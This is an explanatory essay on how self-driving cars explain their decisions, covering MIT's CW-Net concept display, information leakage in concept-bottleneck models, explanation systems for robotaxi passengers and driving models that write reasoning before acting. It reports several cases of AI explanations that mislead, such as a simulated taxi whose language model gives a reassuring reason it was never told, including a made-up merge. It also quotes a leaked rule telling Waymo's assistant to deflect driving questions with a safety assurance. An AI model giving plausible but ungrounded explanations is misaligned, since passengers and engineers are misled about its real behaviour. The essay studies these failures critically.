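Here *E* is the encoding network, *C* is the concept classifier and *R* is the new reward layer. The researchers froze the original network *E*, so training changed only the parts they had added. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the classifier learned from 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. The researchers also designed CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions.

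To see how a concept can stop the car, suppose the reward is the score for "moving forward" minus twice the score for "approaching stopped vehicle".

| Candidate path | "Moving forward" | "Approaching stopped vehicle" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.9 | 0.8 | -0.7 |
| Slow down | 0.5 | 0.4 | -0.3 |
| Stop | 0.1 | 0.1 | -0.1 |

The car stops because that path has the highest reward. If "approaching stopped vehicle" had scored zero on every path, the rewards would have been 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the car would have carried on. The concept caused the stop in the sense that changing its score changes the decision.

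A separate text generator that writes "Slowing because the road is wet" has no such connection to the brakes. Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful", which provides certain guarantees about its explanations. The researchers trained CW-Net after the planner, but it becomes part of the planner, so it is not a post-hoc explanation in the usual sense. It therefore avoids Rudin's objection that a separate explanation must disagree with the black box somewhere. That objection would apply again if a company left the original planner in charge and ran CW-Net alongside it only for the display.

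Forcing every decision through a list of named concepts could have made the car drive worse. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) reports that the team found a difference of less than 1% in driving performance between CW-Net and leading driving algorithms. Tomov is a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors. The figure is reassuring about ordinary driving, but an average can hide large differences in the rare situations that worry a safety driver.

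### The traffic cone and the missing vehicle

The researchers tested CW-Net on a private track with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. They used an early, experimental planner that drove competitively but had known gaps, so there were faults to find.

In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. As a counterfactual test, the researchers removed the cone, and the car still stopped.

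If the driver had relied on his mistaken first guess, he would have expected trouble at every cone and been unprepared for a stop on an empty stretch of road. An engineer who believed him might have spent days examining how the planner handles cones.

Removing the cone showed that the car would stop without it, but didn't prove that the phantom vehicle was the cause. A more direct test would be to set the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and run the planner again. If the car then drove on, as in the invented example, the stop must have depended on that concept. If it still stopped, one or more of the other concepts must have been enough to stop it, because the reward layer has no other information.

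Even a successful test of this kind would leave an engineer with two possible causes. The planner's encoding might contain something that resembles a stopped vehicle, or the concept classifier might have misclassified a sound encoding. Tomov blames the planner, which he describes as "hallucinating" a vehicle because of its past training data. Running the original planner at the same spot without CW-Net would help check this. If it also stopped, the fault probably lay in the encoding, and retraining the classifier would remove the evidence from the display without fixing the fault.

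### The cyclist the planner ignored

In another test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist. The driver believed the car had recognised the cyclist and was behaving correctly. But the display showed a low score for "close to cyclist", and once he noticed this, he became more careful around the cyclist.

Later analysis showed that he was right to be careful. The planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency system had braked when the car got too close. MIT News attributes the unsafe path to a model that wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains more precisely that the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't set up to use information about cyclists.

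This is the most persuasive of the tests because the car's behaviour looked perfect, so counting successful stops would not have exposed the fault. The car was relying on its emergency system, the last safeguard, every time. A driver who trusted the planner might have waited too long on the day that system failed.

However, CW-Net did not explain why the car stopped. Its concepts explain the planner's choice of path, and the planner had chosen to keep going. The display was only evidence that the obvious reason was wrong. People found out about the emergency braking by examining the system afterwards. For the driver, "the car" includes every system that can work the brakes, so even a faithful explanation of the planner may not fully explain what the car does.

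The preprint also lists an F1 score of 0.00 for the bicycle concept. F1 is a measure of accuracy that is zero when a classifier never correctly detects its target. If the same weakness was present on the track, the display would have shown a low score beside any cyclist, so the score told the driver nothing specific about this one. The zero score is consistent with a planner that had no information about cyclists, because a classifier can't detect a concept that is missing from the encoding. An engineer could also have found the gap in a table of test results before anyone sent the car towards a cyclist.

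In a third situation, the car stopped near parked cars. According to a footnote in the preprint, the researchers used a parallel version of CW-Net here. Its concepts appear on the display but don't determine the car's path. The explanation may still have been correct and may have helped the driver. But the guarantee of causal faithfulness doesn't apply, because the car would still stop even if every concept score in the parallel version were changed.

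### Testing people's predictions

A few stops on a private track can show that a display is capable of helping. To find out whether it usually does, the researchers asked larger groups of people to predict the car's behaviour. The preprint included an online study of 120 people. The studies in the published paper are different, according to The Rundown:

| Study | Participants | Reported result |
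|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | 9 Motional experts and 30 non-experts | Better predictions with explanations |
| Situational awareness | 99 people who passed attention checks | Better predictions with concepts than with speed and steering information, including in surprising events |

The comparison in the second study is good because the other participants also saw relevant information, about speed and steering. If they had seen nothing extra, any display that drew attention to the road might have seemed useful. The concepts still helped more than the speed and steering information did.

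The driving scenes in the second study came from public roads in Las Vegas. The Rundown reports that a person was driving when the team recorded them, so Tomov's mention of data collection on both the track and public roads doesn't mean that CW-Net drove the car through city traffic. The study is evidence about how people interpret the display in realistic scenes, not about how safely a car with CW-Net in control would handle them.

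The participants also had an easier job than a safety driver, because they could give the display their full attention and a wrong prediction had no consequences. Better predictions suggest a better mental model, but a driver also has to act on that model in time, and nobody has yet shown that CW-Net prevents crashes.

### Concepts that are wrong about the road

The concept classifier makes many mistakes. The preprint gives it a precision of 23%, meaning that only 23 of every 100 concepts it reported were present, and a recall of 77%, meaning that it reported 77 of every 100 concepts that were present. The Rundown reports that validation results published with the Nature paper also contain classification errors.

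An explanation can be good even when the concept it reports is wrong, as "braked for a man on a poster" would be. "Approaching stopped vehicle" was useful near the traffic cone because there was no stopped vehicle on the road, but the planner was apparently responding to one.

The driver can't treat every false concept as a warning, though. If most of the concepts that light up are false and the car usually drives normally, he may learn to ignore the display. He also needs to know how much each concept matters to the decision. In the invented example, "approaching stopped vehicle" scores only 0.1 on the chosen path, even though it is why the car stopped. The informative scores are the high ones that ruled out the other paths. A display that showed only the scores for the chosen path would be accurate but would probably mislead him.

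Like the language model Steerling-8B, CW-Net doesn't show why a concept received its score. When the phantom vehicle appears on the display, the driver can't tell whether a shadow, a kerb or something in the training data produced it. The engineer has to find out by changing the scene, as the researchers did with the cone.

### Information hidden in the scores

CW-Net has the structure of a concept-bottleneck model, which first predicts human-readable concepts and then must base its final prediction on them. Such a bird classifier might detect "yellow legs" and "blue wings" before it predicts "barn swallow". The design works as intended only if the concept scores encode only the concepts. In practice, they often encode other information too, which researchers call leakage.

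*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a model that has two yes-or-no concepts and should answer "yes" if either is present. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its score for the first concept is 0.05 when both concepts are absent and 0.30 when only the second is present. Both scores are below 0.5, so both correctly count as "absent". But the final layer receives the exact score, and can use 0.30 as a sign that the answer is "yes". The first concept's score is therefore enough to answer the whole question, and a test of how accurately the model detects that concept would not reveal this.

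The difference between values of 0.05 and 0.30 for "close to cyclist" might carry information about a wet road. The driver would read both values as "no cyclist", but the difference would affect whether the car brakes, because the reward layer uses it.

Leakage occurs because it helps the model get the right answers. When developers train the whole model at once, they minimise a combination of two errors:

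$$\lambda\,L_{\text{concepts}}+L_{\text{task}}$$

*L*₍concepts₎ measures mistakes about the concepts and *L*₍task₎ measures mistakes in the final answer. If the developers choose a small *λ*, the model can improve its answers by storing extra information in the concept scores, with little penalty. Parisini and colleagues found that a larger *λ* reduced this leakage but did not eliminate it. By their definition, there is no leakage if developers train the two parts separately and pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Missing concepts can also cause leakage. A model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy may have a concept for how aggressive the tumour looks but none for whether the cancer has spread. If it can infer the spread from the image, it may encode that information in the score for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrected the score would then change the recommendation for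 reasons unrelated to how the tumour looks.

They measure the leakage in concept *i* by comparing how much the predicted score *ĉ*ᵢ and the true label *c*ᵢ each reveal about the answer *y*:

$$\text{leakage}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the answer, so the result is between 0 and 1. A result above zero means the score contains more information about the answer than the concept itself does.

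CW-Net rules out one source of leakage, because training can't change the frozen encoding. But the display shows graded scores, and if the reward layer receives the same scores, they can carry hidden information. The preprint's results give some reason to suspect leakage. The reward layer can reproduce the planner's driving almost perfectly from the classifier's scores, yet it would be surprising if a classifier with a precision of 23% described the road accurately. Leakage could explain this, but the graded scores could also be better than the precision suggests, since a rare concept can have low precision even when its score rises and falls at the right times.

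A standard way to look for leakage is to replace the predicted concept scores with the true values. A model that relies on its concepts should then do at least as well as before. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that classified pictures of simple shapes. Both detected every concept and classified every picture correctly. With the true values, one model still did as well as its type of final layer could, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of that level. A drop like this is firm evidence of leakage, but leakage can also occur without a drop.

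Kenny and colleagues' system could be tested the same way if people labelled the concepts in a set of driving scenes. If the car then chose much worse paths, its original decisions must have depended on something other than the concepts on the display. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels no longer relate to the pictures, and retrains the model. If the model still gives accurate answers, it must be getting its information some other way. One widely used type of model leaked strongly in these tests because its final layer used continuous scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests whether the model's scores for the concepts that should be least relevant to the answer still predict it.

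### Whether a car should have some leakage

Preventing leakage can make a model less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is often necessary because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for "scales" will do badly if it can use only the concepts on its list. He proposes training models so that they also give good answers when someone supplies the true concept values, and calls leakage "benign" if it allows this. He adds that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its answers if an important concept is missing.

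This argument is strong for a car, because no list of concepts will cover everything that can happen on a street, and a planner without a concept for a rolling football might brake late. But the argument concerns accuracy and the ability to correct the model. It doesn't support the claim that the display lists everything that influenced the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts as legitimate the concern that leakage may make corrections unreliable when conditions differ from the training data. A safety driver most needs to understand the car in those unfamiliar conditions.

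Another approach is to limit how much can leak. MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes a method from March 2026 that extracts concepts from what a model has already learned and lets it use only five for each prediction, which is about as many as a driver could read. The method was more accurate than other concept-bottleneck models at identifying birds and skin lesions, but less accurate than ordinary black-box models.

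For now, "causally faithful" is a fair description of CW-Net's main version if it means that the concept scores determine the planner's choice. It is too strong if a driver takes it to mean that the words on the screen, in their ordinary sense, describe why the planner braked. Tomov contrasts CW-Net with natural language explanations, which can be easy to understand and still inaccurate. Concept labels are also natural language, so they may be inaccurate in the same way.

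### What a safety driver can use

On their project page, the researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner, according to The Rundown. They also acknowledge that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a display in a production car must not distract the driver.

A driver can't watch a cyclist while looking down to work out what a score of 0.2 for "close to cyclist" means. CW-Net helped the test driver between encounters. After seeing a low score and thinking about it, he was more careful the next time. MIT News suggests that a driver with this knowledge could slow down or switch to manual control sooner in similar situations. The display could therefore be more useful after the drive, when the driver and an engineer can review the recording and agree on what to watch for.

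The doctors in the Michigan trial also saw evidence that a model was using the wrong information, but it did little to protect them. The driver had some advantages because he met the same situation repeatedly, the display named the concept in words, and he was there to look for faults in an experimental car. But a driver on his hundredth uneventful shift might be no more alert than a busy doctor.

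In the cyclist test, the perception system detected a cyclist while the planner's concept score stayed low. A program could compare the two continuously and warn the driver when they disagree, so that he could take the wheel without having to read a probability. With a classifier as imprecise as the one in the preprint, though, the program might produce so many false alarms that he would switch it off.

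## A robotaxi passenger who asks why the car stopped

A safety driver can review his car's mistakes between shifts, but a robotaxi passenger may ride in a given car only once, and she can't take over if she distrusts it. Suppose she is reading her phone when a delivery van pulls out of a side road ahead. The car can't move over because a cyclist is beside it, so it brakes hard. She looks up after the van has gone and asks why the car stopped.

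To answer the passenger, software has to identify the event she means, find out what caused it and put the cause into words. It can fail at any of these steps and still give an answer that sounds confident.

### What Waymo's assistant can answer

In July 2026 Waymo announced a voice assistant for the Ojai, its purpose-built robotaxi. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), the assistant is Gemini, Google's AI system, and a passenger activates it by pressing an icon on the screen. She can ask it to cool the cabin, find a coffee shop or tell her the history of a monument. She can also use it to request that the car pull over, but it has no other control over the car's movement or route. It has no access to real-time driving data, so it can't determine why the car has just stopped.

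Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes the Gemini assistant as entirely independent of the Waymo Driver, Waymo's name for its driving system. Waymo's older Jaguar cars don't have the assistant, according to Carscoops' *You Can Now Chat To Waymo’s Newest Robotaxi*.

Gülen (2025) reported in December that the researcher Jane Manchun Wong had found instructions for Waymo's unreleased assistant in the code of the company's app. In *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*, Wong quotes a rule that the assistant must never explain, confirm or deny anything about the car's real-time driving. If a passenger questioned a manoeuvre, one approved reply was that the assistant couldn't analyse specific driving moments, but that the system was designed with a strong focus on safety.

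Waymo may have dropped this rule before the release. It changed at least one other instruction. The early version told the assistant to direct passengers who wanted to pull over to a button on the screen, but the released assistant can make that request itself. Even if the rule is gone, the assistant couldn't give the actual reason for a stop without driving data.

Refusing to answer is better than inventing a reason. But the passenger would learn nothing about this stop from a general assurance about safety, because she would hear the same one whether the car had stopped for a van or for a picture on a bus shelter. The early instructions also mention a three-dimensional view of what the car detects and a button that calls a support agent. The view might show her the cyclist, but not whether the cyclist contributed to the braking.

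### What passengers ask

In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) collected over 300 questions from 17 people. Each participant watched six 30-second videos, four of which included a crash or near-crash, and typed questions to what seemed to be a self-driving car. A researcher actually typed the answers, using expert notes about each scene, and the videos came from cars with human drivers.

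| Subject of the question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The surroundings and the state of the car | 15.5% | "Are your sensors working?" |
| Checking a guess about what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| Challenging the car's decision | 18.5% | Why did the car move forward with another car in front? |
| Damage, injuries and what to do next | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
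| What the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |

Participants asked three or four follow-up questions, on average, for each main question. One participant asked why the car had moved into the centre lane, and then whether it could have used the right lane instead. Similarly, the robotaxi passenger might learn about the van and then ask why the car didn't steer around it. To answer, the software needs information about the cyclist too.

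In a second experiment, with 83 people, GPT-3, an early language model, used the same kind of notes to answer questions. One group only watched the videos, and its median score on a quiz about the events was 56.7. The median was 65.1 for a second group that also read a written account of each event, 58.3 for a third that watched the videos and could ask questions, and 65.1 for a fourth that got both the account and the questions. Being able to ask questions without reading the account did not significantly improve scores over only watching the videos.

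About 95% of the model's answers about the events were accurate, so wrong answers were not the problem. But only 42% of the third group's questions were about the event they had just watched, so they missed much of what the quiz covered. The comparison somewhat favours the written account, because the quiz was based on the same notes. Even so, a passenger who didn't notice the van can't ask about it. A robotaxi would do better to give her a short account first and then let her ask for more.

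The model did much worse on general questions about self-driving cars, which its notes didn't cover. It answered only 61% correctly in one group and 48% in the other, although its instructions were to say when it had no information.

### A fixed sentence

The fastest way to produce the short account is to fill in a sentence template. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) used sentences such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane", which combine the car's action with another road user's type, behaviour and position.

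The software chooses what to put in the explanation by running a decision tree that predicts the car's action from the objects around it. If the prediction matches what the car did, the software follows the tree's path to that prediction, uses SHAP to find the features that mattered most, and includes them in the explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the software uses fixed rules to choose the reason from the simulator's perfect record of the scene, which a car on a real street doesn't have.

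The tree can give the wrong reason for a stop because it only predicts the planner's behavior. It could predict braking because of the cyclist when the planner braked because of the van. The explanation would be more reliable if the planner recorded a reason, such as "give way to van", and the software printed it. That requires a planner that works with such reasons, and a neural network that only outputs a path has none to record.

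Ready-made sentences can sound natural. *X-Blocks* (Zadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed explanations that people had written for driving scenes. It sorted them into 32 kinds of situation and found that they reused a limited number of sentence patterns. Developers could write a sentence for each kind of situation, but some stops will fit none of them, and an event logged just before a stop may not have caused it.

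### Rerunning the scene without the van

Balint Gyevnar and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh use simulation to look for the cause of a car's behaviour. Gyevnar's essay *Cars that Explain*, from Agents Lab, proposes building explanations on a planner that predicts what other drivers are trying to do and compares different manoeuvres. The explanation can then contrast what happened with what would have happened otherwise. People seem to think about causes in a similar way. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological models in which people imagine several alternative versions of an event before explaining it.

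To explain the stop on the narrow street, the software would go back to a few seconds before the car braked and run the planner many times, slightly varying how everyone moves. It would then change one thing about the scene and repeat the runs. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Scene | Chance of hard braking | Drop from the real scene |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened, with van, cyclist and wet road | 95% | |
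| The van stays in the side road | 5% | 90 points |
| No cyclist beside the car | 35% | 60 points |
| Dry road | 93% | 2 points |

The software tells the passenger that the car braked because a van pulled out and a cyclist left it no room to move over. The explanation mentions the van first and can leave out the road surface.

The order depends on how the software measures importance. The table measures each change against this particular scene. The software could instead ask how much a condition *c* matters on average, given how often the other conditions occur:

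$$\text{effect of }c=P(\text{brake}\mid c)-P(\text{brake}\mid\text{not }c)$$

Suppose that on this street a van pulls out in 90% of similar scenes, while a cyclist is beside the car in only 10%, and that the two are independent. Ignore the road surface, and suppose that without the van the chance of braking is 5% whether or not there is a cyclist. For the van, the calculation is:

$$(0.1\times0.95+0.9\times0.35)-0.05=0.36$$

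For the cyclist, it is:

$$(0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.05)-(0.9\times0.35+0.1\times0.05)=0.54$$

Now the cyclist comes first, because on a street where vans pull out all the time, the cyclist made this occasion different. Both orders are defensible and a developer has to choose one, so a company could choose whichever makes its car look better.

Simulation is also slower than printing a fixed sentence. If one run took 50 milliseconds and the software did 100 runs for each of the four scenes, a single processor would need 20 seconds. The car could do the runs in parallel, or start them as soon as it braked, before the passenger asked.

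The method can miss a cause that isn't in the simulation. If the car had braked for a picture of a man on a bus shelter, removing the real road users one at a time would change nothing, so the software has to remove the objects the car detected, whether or not they exist. It also has to simulate every system that can apply the brakes. In Kenny and colleagues' test, simulating the planner alone would not have reproduced the emergency stop for a cyclist. If simulated cyclists keep further away from cars than real ones do, the software will underestimate how much the cyclist mattered.

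The answer can include a recording as well as words. In an example from Agents Lab, a passenger asks about a sudden stop, and the car shows her a recording of a small child chasing a ball towards it. This would help a passenger who had been looking at her phone, and she could judge the recording for herself.

### A language model that may only choose the words

Once the software has established the cause, a language model can put it into words and answer follow-up questions, but it may add causes the software did not find. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (November 2026), Klymenko tested a design that limits this risk. The system monitors simulated industrial sensors, such as one that measures the level in a tank.

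When a reading looks wrong, conventional programs known as detectors decide whether the process really changed, the instrument is faulty or something corrupted the data on the way. If they can't tell, they report the cause as undetermined. The language model receives this decision with the evidence for it, and writes a short explanation and recommends what to check next. The operator sees its reply only if it passes six rules:

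1. The reply has the required format.
2. It gives the detectors' decision as the cause.
3. Every number in it also appears in the evidence, allowing for rounding.
4. The recommended check is on the approved list for that cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause.
6. The explanation is no longer than 80 words.

If the reply breaks any rule, or the language model doesn't respond, the operator gets a fixed sentence instead:

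$$\text{text shown}=\begin{cases}r & \text{if } r \text{ passes all six rules}\\ T(F) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *r* is the model's reply, *F* is the set of facts about the incident, and *T* is the template that turns those facts into a fixed sentence.

In a robotaxi, these rules would block a sentence that blamed the rain. They would also block any mention of the cyclist if the decision named only the van, so the passenger would get only half of a good explanation. To prevent this, a car company would have to let the decision include more than one cause.

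### How well the rules worked

The detectors were right about 234 of 260 incidents, or 90%. When four language models had to find the cause themselves from the detectors' evidence, the best was right in 59% of incidents and the worst in 47%. With only the raw readings, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 41%, and two of them gave the instrument as the cause almost every time.

This supports leaving the decision to the detectors, at least when the models are this small. All four could run on one graphics card, and Klymenko did not test the leading commercial systems. He also developed both the detectors and the simulated incidents, which may have favoured the detectors.

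Of the models' 1,300 explanations, 1,296 followed the rules, and the other four only lacked a closing bracket. Enforcing the rules therefore made almost no difference in this test. It is more of a guarantee in case someone later changes the model or its instructions and the explanations start to break the rules.

An explanation can pass all six rules and still be unfaithful. Klymenko rated 50 of the accepted explanations himself and found four that misdescribed the evidence. Three of them described growing random noise in a sensor as a steady error in one direction. Both are instrument faults, so the explanations stated the correct cause and passed the rules. Other explanations attached a real number to the wrong quantity. They said a reading had been stuck for 40 seconds, when that was how long the detectors took to decide. A robotaxi could similarly tell its passenger that the van was 40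 metres away when 40 was the car's speed.

The rules also can't correct the detectors' mistakes. The detectors were wrong in 26 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents presented the mistake as fact. A robotaxi that mistook a poster for a pedestrian would tell its passenger that it had stopped for a pedestrian.

The smallest model typically took 0.23 seconds, but only 14% of its explanations quoted a measurement from the evidence. The largest took about 15 seconds and quoted one in 65% of its explanations. Klymenko suggests showing the fixed sentence at once and replacing it when the better explanation is ready. That would work well in a car, where the passenger wants to know immediately that there was a reason and may want the details later.

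### A guess from the video

A language model that can process video could guess why the car stopped. It needs only a camera, so a company could add it to any car without changing the planner. Zadeh and colleagues mention two such systems, ADAPT and DriveGPT4, which describe a car's actions from video and give reasons for them.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) reviews several systems that combine driving with language models. It lists slow responses, made-up content and reliance on a single forward-facing camera among their weaknesses. A forward camera would show the van but not the cyclist, so the passenger would get a correct but incomplete answer.

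The guess is least reliable when the car has made a mistake. If it stopped for something that wasn't there, the video shows an ordinary street, and a model that has learned from human explanations will probably find an ordinary reason, such as a wet road. (A model that writes out its reasoning and then drives is a different case, because the text may affect the driving.)

| Method | What it needs | Speed | How it can be wrong |
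|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | A planner that logs its reasons, or a model that imitates it | Almost instant | No sentence fits, or the logged event didn't cause the stop |
| Simulation | A copy of the driving software and realistic simulated road users | Possibly many seconds, less if run in parallel | The real cause is missing from the simulation |
| Language model with recorded facts | An established cause and the evidence for it | 0.2 to 15 seconds in Klymenko's tests | It combines true facts wrongly, or repeats a wrong decision |
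| Language model with video | A camera | Often too slow for live use | It gives a plausible reason that has nothing to do with the planner |

The first three work well together. Simulation can find the cause, a language model can word it, and a fixed sentence can be given to the passenger while they wait for the explanation. A guess from video adds nothing worth the risk, except perhaps a description of the scene that the software labels as a description, not a reason.

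### Explaining before anyone asks

The passenger may be too startled to ask, or may not know that she can. Braoui and colleagues built a simulated taxi that can explain its actions without being asked. Its passenger can request a faster ride, a more comfortable ride or a stop. One language model interprets the request. A second compares it with what the car is doing and triggers an explanation only if the car is clearly going against the request for a clear safety reason. A third writes the explanation in one or two sentences.

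For example, when the passenger had asked to go fast and the car slowed near a traffic light, the explanation was "I'm slowing down slightly because we're approaching a traffic light just ahead."

The third model isn't given the reason the car slowed down. It receives the request, the car's action and a summary of the surroundings, and is instructed to name the most safety-relevant thing nearby in a reassuring tone. The red light may well have been the reason, but the system would name it even if the car had braked for something else. In another example, the passenger hears that the car is accelerating to merge smoothly with traffic. Braoui and colleagues present this as a success, but the car couldn't have been merging, because the simulated road had one lane in each direction and the car couldn't change lanes.

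The rule for when to explain also has a gap. It requires a clear safety reason, so a car that braked for no reason might give no explanation. Passengers most need to hear something in that case, even if it is only that the company will investigate.

No passengers took part in the evaluation. The first model interpreted 32 of 33 test requests correctly, but its one error was to treat a request to stop as a request for comfort, which could be dangerous. The researchers judged the explanations by reading them, and thought explanations of small speed changes added little. This is consistent with the finding by Molaei and colleagues that participants had few questions about uneventful drives.

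Timing also limits how much the software can say. Zadeh and colleagues cite earlier research showing that explanations during or just before a manoeuvre demand more mental effort, and recommend naming only the main cause. In the narrow street, the software could say "A van pulled out" while the car is braking and mention the cyclist once it has stopped. Participants in *When2Talk* also considered what the passenger was doing, which is not part of the simulated taxi's rule.

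### Causes and purposes

The car could explain the same cause by saying what happened before the stop ("a van pulled out"), what would have changed the outcome ("without the van, the car would have driven on") or what the braking was for ("to avoid hitting a van").

Gyevnar and colleagues tested which of these types of explanation people prefer. First, 54 people watched short animations of traffic seen from above and explained a blue car's behaviour using each type. Half read that the car was self-driving. Then 382 other people rated 986 of the explanations.

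People rated explanations by purpose significantly higher than counterfactual ones, and they rated an explanation higher the more it seemed to concern the car's goals. The people who wrote the explanations were as likely to mention goals and intentions for a self-driving car as for a human driver. Wording also mattered within each type. An explanation by purpose that said the car was obeying the law and protecting pedestrians averaged 4.8 out of 5 for quality, while another that said "It just followed the directions" averaged 2.06.

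The software can identify why the car stopped by simulating alternative scenes and comparing them. It can then tell the passenger that the car braked to avoid a van. She doesn't need to hear the comparison unless she asks what else the car could have done.

The ratings measured how good the explanations seemed, and nobody tested whether reading them helped people predict what the car would do. Earlier research cited by Gyevnar and colleagues found that counterfactual explanations did help people predict a system's decisions, though the systems were much simpler, such as one that calculated whether someone had drunk too much to drive. An explanation that gives the car's purpose can also make a mistake sound like good judgement. If the car braked because it mistook a poster for a man, "The car braked to avoid a pedestrian" would fairly describe the planner's aim, but the passenger would conclude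 that the car had saved someone's life.

### When the explanation is wrong and the driving is right

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested what happens when a self-driving car drives correctly but explains itself wrongly. In an online experiment, 232 people watched videos from inside a simulated car that explained its actions in speech and on the dashboard. Each person saw nine situations in three versions, with identical driving in each version. One version gave a correct explanation. Another named the right action but gave a wrong reason, such as saying the car was braking for a cyclist when it was braking for a pedestrian. The third got both wrong, such as announcing a merge to the right while the car was braking.

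| Rating | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort with relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

The wrong explanations lowered people's opinion of the driving, even though the driving hadn't changed. This seems a reasonable inference, though it surprised Kaufman and colleagues. If a car announces a cyclist where there is a pedestrian, its detectors may have confused the two. The passenger can't know that the detectors were right and a language model chose the wrong word. Ratings of the driving fell further when the announced action would have caused a crash.

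The experiment had no condition without explanations, so it doesn't show whether a correct explanation is better than none. The participants' average age was under 24, and they saw the same scene with correct and incorrect explanations, which probably made the errors more obvious. Still, the effect was large and appeared in almost every situation. If a company adds an assistant that explains the car's actions but is wrong a few per cent of the time, it could damage passengers' confidence in a car that drives well.

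These participants could see the road, but a passenger who was reading her phone can't check the explanation against what happened. Kaufman and colleagues cite research in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. She might therefore trust a false explanation of bad driving as readily as a true explanation of good driving.

### How much detail to give

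A company can avoid obvious errors in its explanations by keeping them vague. Omeiza and colleagues put 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator for three drives of about four to five minutes each. On one drive, the explanations were vague enough to hide any error, with a red light described as a "traffic sign" and a cyclist as a "vehicle". The other two drives had specific explanations, with errors in 1 of 22 on one drive and 12 of 24 on the other. None of the errors affected the driving. The participants rated their feelings on a scale of 1 to 7.

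| Explanations | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, about 5% wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 50% wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

In a study of 39 people, participants felt no safer with vague explanations than with specific ones that were nearly always right. Their anxiety rose significantly only when half of the specific explanations were wrong. Vague explanations therefore seem to offer little benefit when a car's detectors are good, though a study this size could have missed a small difference.

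Vague explanations are dangerous because a car with poor detectors gains much more from them than a car with good ones. A passenger given such explanations would feel about as calm in a car that misidentifies every second object as in one that almost never makes a mistake, so she would have no reason to get out. Omeiza and colleagues suggest adapting the detail to the audience, since developers need to know about every error and passengers may not.

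The company should tell a passenger about an error if it changed how the car drove. If the car braked hard because it mistook a poster for a man, she should hear that it reacted to a pedestrian who wasn't there, even though she will probably trust it less afterwards. If it mistook a saloon for a van but still drove correctly, the company can leave that error to its engineers.

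## Driving models that write out their reasoning before acting

Some newer driving software, known as a vision-language-action model (VLA), takes in camera images and writes a short chain of reasoning for each manoeuvre before it produces the car's path. A typical text is "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." An answer would therefore already exist when a passenger asks why the car stopped.

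Readers of that sentence will probably assume that the text helped determine the path and that the car stopped because of the pedestrian. Either assumption can be false. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested both assumptions on VLAs from several developers. This problem differs from that of a language model that only describes a cause other software has recorded, because a VLA also drives the car.

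### From camera images to a path

In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chipmaker NVIDIA describes a VLA that works in three steps:

1. An encoder converts the camera images into a form that a language model can process.
2. The language model uses the images and the car's recent movements to write a reason.
3. A second network, the action expert, starts with random numbers and refines them into 64 pairs of acceleration and steering values, which cover the next 6.4 seconds. It works from the language model's internal numbers for the images, the movements and the text.

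In NVIDIA's test this took 99 milliseconds, of which writing the reason took 70. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the process as a product of two probabilities:

$$\pi(a,z\mid o)=\pi(z\mid o)\;\pi(a\mid z,o)$$

Here *o* is what the model receives about the scene, *z* is the text and *a* is the path. The last term contains both *o* and *z*, so the action expert can use the images directly and ignore the text.

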